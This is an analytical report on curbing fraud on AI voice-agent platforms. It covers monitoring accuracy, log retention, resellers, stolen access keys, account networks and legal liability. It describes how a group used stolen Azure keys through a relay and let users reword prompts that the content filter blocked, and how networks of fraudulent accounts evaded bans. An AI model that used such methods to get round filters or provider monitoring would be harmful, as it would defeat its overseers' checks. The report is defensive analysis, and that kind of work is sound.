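The reason is easier to see in odds. Before any flag, the odds that an operator is abusive are 1 to 199. The detector is 45 times as likely to flag an abusive operator as an honest one (90% against 2%), so a flag raises the odds to 45 to 199, or a probability of 18%. If a second detector that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes also flags the operator, the odds are multiplied by 45 again, to about 10 to 1 in favour of abuse.

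| When the platform flags an operator | Abusive operators flagged | Honest operators flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector fires | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| Both fire, with unrelated mistakes | 405 | 40 | 91% |
| Both fire, and half of the first detector's false positives also trigger the second | 405 | 995 | 29% |
| Either fires, with unrelated mistakes | 495 | 3,940 | 11% |

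Requiring both detectors to flag an operator spares 1,950 honest operators and lets another 45 abusive ones through. How well this works in practice depends on whether the detectors' mistakes really are unrelated. Two classifiers that read the same transcript will often make the same mistake, so a content signal and a traffic signal make a better pair. Even these can both wrongly flag a lawful debt collector, which asks people for personal details, provokes complaints and has most of its calls cut short.

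Better accuracy also speeds up review. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per flag, the 2,440 flags take 610 hours, or nearly eight working days for a team of ten. The 445 flags from two unrelated signals take the same team about a day and a half. At $40 an hour, the review cost per abusive operator found falls from $54 to $11.

All of this assumes that 0.5% of operators are abusive, but nobody publishes the true share. Telnyx told the FCC that about 0.2% of its customers were ever the subject of a traceback, but investigators trace only a fraction of suspect calls. The share also varies within a platform. If 5% of new accounts are abusive, the same flag on a new account is right 70% of the time, but if vetting has cut the share among established operators to 0.1%, a flag on one of them is right only 4% of the time. A platform can therefore justify pausing a week-old account on evidence that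 would justify only a phone call to a five-year-old one.

In one search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had started with a group it regarded as risky.

If the platform runs the detector every month and its errors are random, an honest operator has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Real errors aren't random, so most false alarms would probably fall on the same debt collectors and charities. If the platform recorded why a reviewer cleared an operator, the platform and the operator wouldn't have to repeat the conversation every month.

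### How long the logs last

Reviewers can read old conversations only if someone kept them. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs cover live voice conversations and generated speech, but OpenAI keeps none for its separate transcription service.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar rule for companies that connect their software to Claude. Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it needs them to enforce its policies, the law requires it to keep them, or the customer has agreed to different terms. When its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and their scores for up to seven.

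Google's logging periods depend on the model. For the most capable third-party models it offers, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Its contractual *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allows up to 60 days, with human review where necessary.

| Provider | Normal period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention for approved customers |
| Anthropic, most models | Deleted within 30 days | Flagged text up to two years; zero data retention by agreement |
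| Anthropic, most capable models | 30 days | Temporary zero data retention for some customers |
| Google, other developers' most capable models | Up to 30 days | Contract allows up to 60 days |

Thirty days is long enough to investigate a burst of calls that people report the same week, but it can be too short for a romance scam, where the victim may take months to realise what happened. By then the platform will have deleted the conversation unless a classifier flagged it at the time. A platform can reduce the problem by keeping its call log for longer than its transcripts. It needs the log for tracebacks anyway, and the log reveals much less than a recording.

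### Who can have zero data retention, and what it hides

Customers normally have to qualify for zero data retention. OpenAI requires prior approval and makes approved customers responsible for ensuring their users follow its policies. It also offers "Modified Abuse Monitoring", which keeps customers' content out of the abuse logs but lets other features store data.

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, saying that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to preserve zero retention. In September, Anthropic announced its own system, in which customers hold the logs, and gave eligible customers zero retention until it was ready. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, had found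 it difficult to use models that required retention. A voice platform that requires transcripts to be kept can expect the same pressure, particularly if its competitors do not.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* restricts the temporary option to eligible customers' own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. A platform that rents agents to strangers would therefore need such an agreement. Classifiers still check each request as it happens, and Anthropic can withdraw the option after misuse.

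Under zero data retention, a reviewer can't check a complaint against what the agent said, and the provider can't search old calls after learning about a new scam. The provider can still see the number of requests, the billing records and the account's details. In the virus case, the platform's operators used a zero-retention service to conceal content, and Anthropic concluded that safe access to its models for sensitive biology requires some data retention.

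Anthropic's stricter retention rule applies to its newer models, but none of the fraud in the 2026 report used them. The report attributes the misuse it describes to the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, with one exception that involved copying a model's abilities. A platform should therefore base its own retention rule on what an agent does, such as calling strangers or taking payments, rather than on how capable the underlying model is.

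### Which oversight tools already exist

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) assesses 20 ways to oversee AI models while customers are using them. It covers monitoring, checking that the monitoring is truthful, and enforcement, and relies mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. For 15 of the 20 measures, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. These include measuring each customer's usage, tracing requests to an account, filtering outputs, limiting call rates and switching off a deployment.

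Ansari rates a measure as "currently deployable" if a commercial product contains the necessary technology, whether or not the measure would withstand attempts to defeat it. Ansari concludes that the measures are ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

The study also relies heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. The study did not test how many abusive accounts any measure catches.

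Given this result, a voice platform can't plausibly argue that the technology for tracing and limiting its operators doesn't exist. The harder problem is that the deployer in Ansari's scheme is the platform itself, and a platform that earns money from abusive operators can leave the tools switched off. A model developer that sees only the platform's combined traffic may not notice.

### Recording laws, privacy and confidentiality

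The transcripts that reveal fraud also contain the words of people who never agreed to the platform's terms. US federal law allows a call to be recorded with one party's consent, which the operator can give. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent. California lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, so a clinic that secretly recorded 800 reminder calls in a month could face claims of $4 million. Announcing the recording at the start of the call solves most of this problem. Smallest AI's terms make the operator responsible for getting consent, but a platform that stores the recording has its own reason to check that the agent asks for it.

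A platform that analyses the call may need consent for its own role too. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies' customer-service lines sued Google because its AI had transcribed and analysed their calls. In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could count as an outside eavesdropper if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, even if it never did. Other judges have taken a narrower view, and the decision did not settle whether Google broke the law. A cautious platform would still have the agent tell callers that a service provider may review the call for fraud.

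Federal wiretap law also bars companies that provide phone service to the public from monitoring calls at random, except for mechanical or quality checks. Some voice platforms may count as phone companies, as the dispute over the Robocall Mitigation Database showed. These platforms should therefore record the operator's consent to fraud monitoring in their contracts, so they don't have to rely on a phone company's narrower monitoring rights.

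In the European Union, a platform normally processes recipients' data on the operator's instructions. If it analyses transcripts to protect itself and others from fraud, it is probably acting for its own purposes and needs a separate legal basis. Fraud prevention can be a legitimate interest under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, but the platform still has to show that the analysis is necessary and doesn't unfairly override people's privacy. Scanning every call automatically and deleting the harmless ones is easier to defend than keeping all recordings for a year.

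Operators owe their own clients confidentiality. A law firm may not be allowed to let a platform's employee read a conversation with a client, and a clinic's calls can reveal that someone is ill. Microsoft lets qualifying customers apply for modified monitoring if they conclude they have no right to permit human review. Banks and other companies told Anthropic that anyone who reads flagged material must be one of their own staff, trained and cleared to do so.

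However, confidentiality doesn't always require zero retention. OpenAI lets healthcare customers with the appropriate agreement process patient data under some arrangements in which OpenAI keeps that data. Some operators who initially ask for no storage may therefore be satisfied with storage that few people can read and that records each access.

Bargaining power also affects which customers get privacy. For one specialised cybersecurity model, Google by default exempts customers from human review if they have a separate contract, the Google Cloud Master Agreement, while customers on its standard terms are still subject to review. A similar rule on a voice platform would subject a local dentist's calls to review but exempt a national chain's. Company size is a poor guide to how confidential a call is, so the platform should decide whom to exempt based on what the calls are about and how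 well it has vetted the operator.

A platform can limit the intrusion by starting with traffic records and having software scan transcripts before any person reads them. Software can also replace names and card numbers with labels, and a reviewer can start from a summary. These steps make reviews somewhat less accurate. For example, a reviewer who sees "[bank]" instead of the bank's name can't tell whether the agent was impersonating that bank, and may have to open the original anyway.

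### What the misuse reports reveal

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish accounts of misuse they have found and stopped. These accounts are the best public evidence of how monitoring works in practice, although most cases involve hacking, propaganda or written fraud rather than phone calls.

Anthropic discovered a Russian influence operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at the project All Eyes on Wagner. It built automated detection for similar behaviour only afterwards. As with Voiso, the facts came from outside the company. A platform therefore needs an address where banks, reporters and recipients can report an agent, and someone who reads the reports the same day.

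Detection can take weeks, and investigation takes more time. In another case from the 2026 report, criminals used a customer's stolen access key for about three weeks, and a lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. An agent making 1,000 calls an hour for ten hours a day would make 210,000 calls in three weeks. After detecting a suspected Chinese state hacking campaign in September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

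The reports rarely give both the date misuse began and the date the developer stopped it, so readers can't calculate a typical delay. For example, Anthropic counted the dating apps' users over two weeks in April, but the scheme may have run for longer.

Each developer also sees only part of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work more efficient. OpenAI's records of such a network might contain only translations and polite emails.

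Fraud recurs in these reports. Anthropic (2025) includes a romance-scam bot among its cases, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) opens its case studies with romance scams. These cases show that developers can find such fraud, but developers choose which cases to publish, so the reports don't show that romance scams are the most common kind or the easiest to catch.

In a January 2025 report, Google's threat intelligence group examined how hackers and propagandists it already tracked were using Gemini. Starting with known groups is a good way to learn what they do with AI, but it can't show how many unknown fraudsters use the same service.

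None of the reports can provide a detection rate, the share of abusive accounts that a company finds, because nobody knows how many exist. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That would be 90% of such accounts if there were 924 in total, but 5% if there were 16,640. Anthropic also warns in its September 2026 report that the cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

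A platform could estimate its own rate by reading a random sample of accounts, but if 0.5% of accounts were abusive, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about five of them. Using outside tips takes less work. Suppose banks and recipients report 100 operators who turn out to be fraudulent, and the platform's software had already flagged 40 of them. If the reported operators are typical, the software catches about 40% of fraudsters. They probably aren't quite typical, because large and clumsy campaigns attract more reports, which would make the software look better than it is. Even so, outsiders would learn more about a platform's or developer's monitoring from this figure, published every year, than from another set of case studies. Platforms and developers already have the records to calculate it.

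## Operators hidden behind resellers, stolen keys and replacement accounts

When monitoring flags an account, the platform may not know who was using it. The customer on file may be a reseller that passes its access on to its own customers, an honest business whose access key was stolen, or an already removed operator using a new name.

### What a reseller hides

Resale is often legitimate. A marketing agency might rent agents from a platform, set them up for 50 dental clinics and bill each clinic for the whole service. The platform's customer is the agency, so the platform may know little about the clinics. The model developer and the carrier know even less, because their customer is the platform.

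Combining the clinics' traffic in one agency account hides changes that would stand out if each clinic had its own. Suppose the agency has 50 clients that each make 40 calls a day, and one of them, a fraudster, suddenly makes 400. The agency's total rises only 18%, from 2,000 calls to 2,360. If the platform notices anyway and suspends the agency, it cuts off 49 honest clinics along with the fraudster.

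Other resellers operate without the developer's permission. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a large market in China for access to Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic does not offer there. A buyer points their software at the seller's server abroad, which forwards each request to Anthropic through one of the seller's accounts. Anthropic receives the seller's internet address and account details, but not the buyer's. Some buyers resell the access, adding another intermediary.

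These sellers charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic. They register accounts in bulk to collect free credits, split one flat-rate subscription among several people, and buy other customers' unused allowances. Some also use accounts opened with stolen cards, though Qian, who relied partly on informal conversations, could not establish how many. The buyers include professors, students and software developers who mainly want a cheaper tool. Their ordinary requests make it harder to detect a fraudster who uses the same seller.

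A seller can also cheat its own buyers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial sellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and only one had a valid company registration.

The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three popular sellers. They sent each model a set of test questions and compared its answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two sellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

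When Zhang and colleagues tested fingerprinting on services whose real model they knew, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures. But in four of them, the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which a seller trying to save money has little reason to supply. Careless routing or confusion between closely related models might explain those four. The results cover only three sellers, and the other 14 may be better or worse.

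Buying from such a seller would undermine a voice platform's safety testing, because the platform might test its agents on one model and run them on another. The sellers' models were sometimes more permissive than the official ones when responding to harmful requests, and sometimes less. The seller could also read every conversation, including a clinic's calls with its patients.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

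Unofficial sellers need many accounts, partly because developers keep closing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude to train their own models. According to Anthropic, they got access through commercial resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers, and spread its traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

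The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 each. One busy programmer could produce 670 exchanges, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Similarities between the accounts exposed them. Hundreds sent variations of the same prompt, and some shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

A phone fraudster could use the same structure to get around call limits, so a platform has to look for scripts, callback numbers or payment destinations that accounts share.

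### Microsoft's case against the key thieves

An access key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to prove that it may use the service. Anyone who has the key can send requests at the customer's expense, so a thief who steals one doesn't need a false identity.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that a software architect received a $25,000 bill in April for AI use they had not authorised. Another organisation was billed nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. At ViKing's prices, $25,000 would cover the language model costs of about 385,000 scam calls. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security, and his team examined data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026 from 5,871 infected computers. The data contained dozens of valid keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens, which keep a user logged in. A thief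 who copies one can bypass both the password and the second login step.

The best-documented case concerns pictures rather than calls. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make images that its rules prohibit. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains how a group sold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service:

1. The user typed a description of a picture into a program called de3u.
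2. The group's software attached a stolen key and sent the request to Microsoft through a relay server.
3. Microsoft's service accepted the key as a paying customer's and made the picture, unless its content filter intervened.
4. The relay saved a copy and sent the picture to the user. The group's system could also strip out the label that identified Microsoft's service as the source.
5. If the filter blocked the request, de3u told the user, who could try other wording.

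Users made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) states that the group's members collected keys that customers had exposed in public sources. This can happen when a programmer forgets to remove a key before publishing code. Microsoft does not know how the group obtained every key.

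Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court let the company seize a website the group depended on. After the court papers became public in January, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

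The lawsuit was more successful than Google's suit against Outsider in one respect, because it identified some of the people responsible. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, credits the seizures with cutting off the group's revenue but reports no judgment or arrests in this case. Three of the four named defendants ran relays that also worked with other companies' AI services, so losing access to Microsoft's did not necessarily put them out of business. Microsoft also took about five months to sue after discovering the abuse, which is far too long to stop a campaign of calls.

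Vetting can't prevent this kind of theft, but limits on each key can reduce the damage. Kirk recommends capping how much a key can spend and accepting it only from approved internet addresses. A clinic that makes 40 calls a day spends about $15 at ViKing's prices. A $30 daily cap would limit a thief to 78 calls a day. The clinic would have to raise the cap before an unusually busy day, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with a $25,000 bill.

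### When a replacement account pays

An operator that loses its account has a reason to open another if:

**E × H > A + U**

E is what the operator earns per hour, and H is the number of hours before the platform removes the account. A is the cost of obtaining the account, and U is the cost of using it, such as call charges and subscription fees. Heiding and colleagues' estimate of $1 to $3 per line per hour already allows for running costs, so when E is based on it, U includes only extra charges, such as a sign-up fee.

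Some of the prices for A are public. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of a phone verification, in which a seller receives the code that a website texts to a new user. The figures cover the year to July 2025 and come from the research behind *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which tracked more than 500 websites and apps. For identity checks, the table uses the $15 forged ID described earlier and a case from Qian, in which black-market sellers offered eye scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 to pass the checks of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project.

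| What the fraudster buys | Price | Time to earn it back with 3 lines | With 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, United States | $0.26 | 2 to 5 minutes | 3 to 9 seconds |
| Phone verification, Japan | $4.93 | 33 to 99 minutes | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Picture of a forged ID | $15 | 1 hour 40 minutes to 5 hours | 3 to 9 minutes |
| A real person's eye scan | $30 | 3 hours 20 minutes to 10 hours | 6 to 18 minutes |

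Three lines are enough to make 100 calls an hour. These prices are not for verified accounts on a voice platform, which could cost more if the platform also checks the business.

Suppose a fraudster pays $15.26 for a forged ID and a US phone verification, then earns $2 an hour on each of three lines. If the platform removes the account after six hours, the fraudster has earned $36, a profit of about $21. If removal takes only two hours, the fraudster earns $12 and loses about $3. With 100 lines, the fraudster recovers the $15.26 in less than five minutes, and hardly any platform could investigate that quickly. Faster detection therefore makes replacement accounts unprofitable only if the call limit is also low.

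| Control | Term it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on simultaneous calls | E | Going from 100 lines to 3 cuts earnings by 97% |
| Faster detection | H | Going from six hours to two cuts earnings by two thirds |
| Identity check or forfeited deposit | A | A $100 deposit adds 11 to 33 hours to the break-even time with three lines |
| Sign-up fee, no free credit | U | The fraudster pays before the first call |

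Failed attempts also raise the cost of an account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 26 cents per attempt, with no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first supplier and no more than 29 cents from the second. If a platform recognises four out of five of a fraudster's attempts to return, and each attempt requires a new $15 ID, a working account costs $75. Three lines earning $2 an hour each would take 12 and a half hours to recover that.

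Free credits have the opposite effect. According to Qian, resellers collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, which is worth 19 times the average price of a US phone verification. Kirk describes a service called Poison Claude that hoarded $100 credits from Amazon's cloud business and had nearly 900 active users. A platform can avoid paying for this fraud by releasing free credit only after vetting the operator, though honest customers would wait a little longer to try the service.

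The formula is less reliable for a fraudster who expects to take $20,000 from one victim, because a single call can pay for hundreds of accounts. It also assumes the operator returns to the same platform, but an operator who finds the price too high may go to a competitor with weaker checks.

### Comparing the remedies

A platform has several ways to find the person behind an account, and each works against different kinds of concealment.

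| Remedy | Most useful against | Way around it | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers identify their clients | Resale | Invented client details | Paperwork for every client |
| Each request carries a client code | Resale | Several codes for one client | Small once the software works |
| The reseller answers for its clients | Resale | A reseller with no assets | Refusals of small or unusual clients |
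| The platform links accounts | Returning operators, account networks | New card and device each time | Wrong matches between firms that share them |
| Companies share warnings | Operators that move elsewhere | New details at each company | One mistake can affect several accounts |

#### Making resellers name their clients

A platform can require a reseller to collect the same details from its clients that the platform would, and to hand them over on request. Phone carriers must already vet the carriers whose calls they accept, and the FCC counts resellers of internet calling as providers. Microsoft's rules for its generative AI services require customers to have measures for detecting fraudulent users, both at sign-up and afterwards. A platform can test whether a reseller vets its clients by phoning a few of them at random.

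An agency may reasonably worry that the platform will use its client list to poach its clients. The contract can limit the platform's use of the list to investigations, or let the agency keep the names to itself until the platform asks about a particular client.

A platform that openly allows resale is more likely to learn who an agency's clients are, because a ban gives agencies that ignore it a reason to hide them. Banning resale would be simpler, though. Vapi's terms do so, and Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers to rent out or lend its products without express permission.

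#### Passing on a client code

The reseller can also give each client its own code and attach it to every request from that client. The platform can pass the code to the model developer, which can then notice patterns without knowing the client's name. In the example of the 50 clinics, the tenfold jump would appear under one code, and the platform could suspend that client without affecting the other 49.

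This is a modest version of what *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls "thin" identity, which ties every action by an AI to a responsible human. The paper compares this to banks' KYC rules. It proposes going much further, by creating a new kind of company run by AIs. Every action the company took would carry a digital certificate traceable to its human owners. The paper argues that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

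A simple code works only if the reseller is honest. A dishonest reseller could divide a fraudster's calls among 20 codes so that none looks busy. The platform should check the codes against details that are harder to vary, such as callback numbers and payment destinations. Codes that share a payment destination probably belong to the same client.

#### Holding the reseller answerable

A reseller with 50 paying clients has more to lose than a fraudster with a new account, so penalties are more likely to influence it. A platform could give the reseller 24 hours to name a suspect client, the same time carriers have to answer a traceback. If the reseller can't, the platform could stop it from adding clients until it can. If the reseller keeps failing to name suspect clients, the platform could close its account after giving the honest clients time to move.

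These penalties won't deter a reseller that exists only to shield a fraudster, so the platform has to vet resellers at least as carefully as other customers. Overly severe penalties would give agencies, like heavily fined carriers, a reason to turn away small clients with unusual paperwork.

#### Linking accounts

A platform can compare each new account with those it has removed, looking for the same payment card, device, internet address, website text or agent instructions. Some networks are easy to spot. In one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for one company's free video trial from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 attempts per address.

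More careful fraudsters use a new virtual card for each account, browsers that disguise the device, and connections that change their apparent location. Even so, they have to get every detail right every time, and anyone managing hundreds of accounts will find it hard to avoid reusing something. The law blog internetcases describes a separate case in which Microsoft alleged that two people created more than 580 fraudulent organisation accounts to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy, then sold the certificates to other criminals.

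Links between accounts are most useful when a platform acts on all the linked accounts together. If it closes 20 linked accounts when it detects the first, H falls for the other 19 as well. But two clinics may share an accountant's payment card, and a business centre may give dozens of firms the same address and internet connection. One match should lead to a review. Several unrelated matches, such as a card, a callback number and a script, can justify pausing the new account immediately.

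Kirk also recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a login credential stored on the user's device or in a password manager. Okta has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This is encouraging, but fraudsters may have had little need for them so far because so many services let people sign up with an email address and a text message.

### Sharing warnings between companies

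When a platform removes an operator, its competitors usually don't find out. Microsoft's work with Arkose Labs, a company that specialises in blocking fake sign-ups, suggests that cooperation can help. Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam, had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. The two companies combined automated detection with legal action to seize the group's infrastructure, and Microsoft says fraudulent sign-ups then fell by about 60%.

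That is a large drop, and few other anti-fraud measures have a published result. However, Microsoft measured its own success and doesn't state how long the effect lasted. The figure combines the effects of better detection and the seizures, so it does not show how much sharing information contributed. The partners were a company and a fraud-prevention specialist, which is easier to arrange than cooperation between competitors.

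Anthropic shares technical signs of fraudulent account networks with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. Some of these partners had seen the same behaviour on their own services, which helped Anthropic confirm who was behind the copying campaigns. Anthropic has not published how many accounts this sharing has helped stop.

Voice platforms could start by sharing details that identify a campaign rather than a person, such as callback numbers, web links and the text of a scam script. They could compare payment cards by exchanging codes scrambled with a secret key, so that neither company reveals the card numbers. Each warning should include the type of evidence, the date and an expiry date, because phone numbers and web addresses pass to new owners.

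#### Competition law

Competitors that agree not to serve a customer may violate US antitrust law, even if they consider the customer dishonest. The risk is greater if the customer also competes with them, as a reseller often does. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They had in mind technical data, such as malicious internet addresses, and a shared list of banned customers is harder to defend.

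Platforms can reduce the risk by sharing facts and letting each company decide for itself how to respond. They should leave out prices, sales and the names of customers who are not under suspicion. An outside organisation could run the exchange and admit small platforms on the same terms as large ones. If small platforms were left out, they would receive no warnings, and fraudsters would have an obvious reason to move to them.

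#### Privacy and confidentiality

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US financial institutions that follow certain procedures tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering, without becoming liable to those customers for sharing the information. Platforms lack this protection and have to rely on their contracts, which should state what they may share when they suspect fraud, and with whom.

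In the European Union, a company owner's name or phone number is personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts the use of data about criminal offences, and this restriction may cover a list of suspected fraudsters. People generally have a right to learn what data a company holds about them and to have errors corrected. An exchange that shares only scam scripts and web links avoids much of this difficulty, but it will miss an operator who changes both.

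### Appeals against removal

Even with good evidence, a platform sometimes identifies the wrong operator. In the earlier example with two unrelated warning signals, 40 of the 445 flagged operators were honest. If the platform closes all 445 accounts, and all 40 honest operators appeal along with one in five of the abusive ones, it receives 121 appeals. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes about 60 hours. At $40 an hour, this costs roughly $60 for each honest operator restored, less than a small clinic's monthly bill.

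A workable procedure would have five steps:

1. The platform pauses outgoing calls and tells the operator which rule it suspects the operator of breaking, with the date and number of some of the calls. It doesn't reveal how its detector works.
2. The operator can still download its appointments and contact list, and can keep answering incoming calls unless those are part of the suspected fraud.
3. The operator sends its explanation and evidence, such as records of recipients' consent.
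4. A person who did not make the original decision answers within a fixed time, such as two working days.
5. If the platform made a mistake, it restores the account and its earlier call limit, removes the link to any banned account and corrects every warning it sent to other companies.

A platform that has warned others about a customer can easily neglect to send them a correction. Other platforms may then still refuse a clinic that has won its appeal. Each platform should check a warning against its own evidence before it removes a customer.

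Customers whose keys are stolen need a faster way to regain access. If a thief has used a clinic's key, the platform can cancel it, issue a new one after confirming the clinic's identity, and leave the rest of the account open. The platform should reach the clinic using contact details it had on file before the theft, because the thief may have changed the email address.

A reseller's clients also need a way to appeal, even though they have no contract with the platform. When a platform suspends an agency, it can invite the agency's clinic clients to verify their identities and continue as direct customers. A fraudster among them would have to reveal its identity or leave the platform.

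## When a platform is liable for its operators' conduct

A fraudulent operator that loses its account often disappears, while the platform still has a known address and paying customers. Victims and regulators may therefore try to hold the platform responsible.

US law has no special liability rule for AI agent platforms, so courts apply older tests. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), liability depends mainly on who made the call. Under the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, a company can be liable for knowingly helping a telemarketer that breaks the rule.

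### Who makes a call

With some exceptions, the TCPA forbids anyone to "make" a call to a mobile phone, or "initiate" one to a home line, using an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent. The FCC treats AI-generated voices as artificial. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple that if the violation was wilful or knowing. The recipient doesn't have to prove that the caller was careless. In the earlier example of six hours of fraud, 600 calls would create $300,000 in liability, and 60,000 calls would create $30 million. A platform that counted as the maker of those calls would owe the money even if it knew nothing about the fraud.

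In 2015 the FCC said that who made a call or text depends mainly on who took the steps needed to place it, though another company can also count as the maker if it was closely enough involved. The FCC treated the app Glide as the sender of its invitation texts because it automatically texted everyone in a user's contact list. With another app, TextMe, it treated the users as the senders because they chose whom to invite and pressed a button to send the invitations. The FCC also considered whether a company knowingly let its customers use the service unlawfully.

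An operator that uploads a list of numbers and starts the campaign resembles a TextMe user. A platform looks more like Glide if its software selects the recipients, schedules the calls and redials on its own. Supplying the voice matters less for this test, because the law forbids making the call rather than producing the speech.

How the voice reaches the recipient can matter, however. Mondaq reports that in January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that the artificial-voice provisions cover only how a call is "made or initiated", so they did not cover a video that the recipient had to choose to play. An AI agent that starts speaking when someone answers is much closer to an ordinary robocall.

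Courts may also depart from the FCC's guidance. Recent Supreme Court decisions mean that judges no longer have to defer to the agency's reading of the law, according to Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims*.

Phone companies have a further defence if they only carry calls. Congress did not mean to cover a carrier that neither originates a message nor controls its content, according to a 1991 Senate report cited in *State of Arizona v. Michael D Lansky L.L.C* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2024). An AI platform whose model composes the agent's sentences would be hard to describe that way.

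### Knowingly helping a telemarketer

The Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids a company from giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer if it knows, or consciously avoids knowing, that the other party is breaking the rule. Renting out the agent that makes the calls would almost certainly count as substantial assistance, so most disputes would be about what the platform knew or avoided knowing. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the rule, and the maximum federal penalty is more than $50,000 per violation. Private individuals can sue only if they lost more than $50,000.

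Conscious avoidance means suspecting a violation and choosing not to find out. Universal Processing Services of Wisconsin, a payment processor, opened card accounts for a telemarketing scheme despite warning signs in the applications. The processor made none of the calls, but the accounts let the scheme collect its victims' money. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an order making the processor jointly liable for about $1.7 million. An AI platform that approves an operator in violation of its own vetting rules would be in a similar position.

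The rule covers only calls that seek a purchase or a charitable donation. That includes calls from an agent selling fake debt relief, but may not include calls from an agent that poses as a bank to steal passwords, since it isn't selling anything.

The FTC can also use its general power against unfair practices, which doesn't always require proof of knowledge. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for running a website that let users create and send cheques without adequately verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters entered the false details, but the company produced and delivered the cheques. This precedent may fit better than the telemarketing rule when a platform lets anyone run an agent under a bank's name.

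### Stratics and the words that customers record

Stratics Networks sold "ringless voicemail", a service that puts a recorded message into people's voicemail without giving them a chance to answer. *United States of America v. Stratics Networks Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2024) summarises the government's allegations that Atlas Marketing used the service to sell debt relief. Atlas allegedly told people they could be out of credit card debt in 24 months, but didn't put their monthly payments towards their debts. Stratics allegedly delivered more than 23 million of Atlas's messages between August and November 2020.

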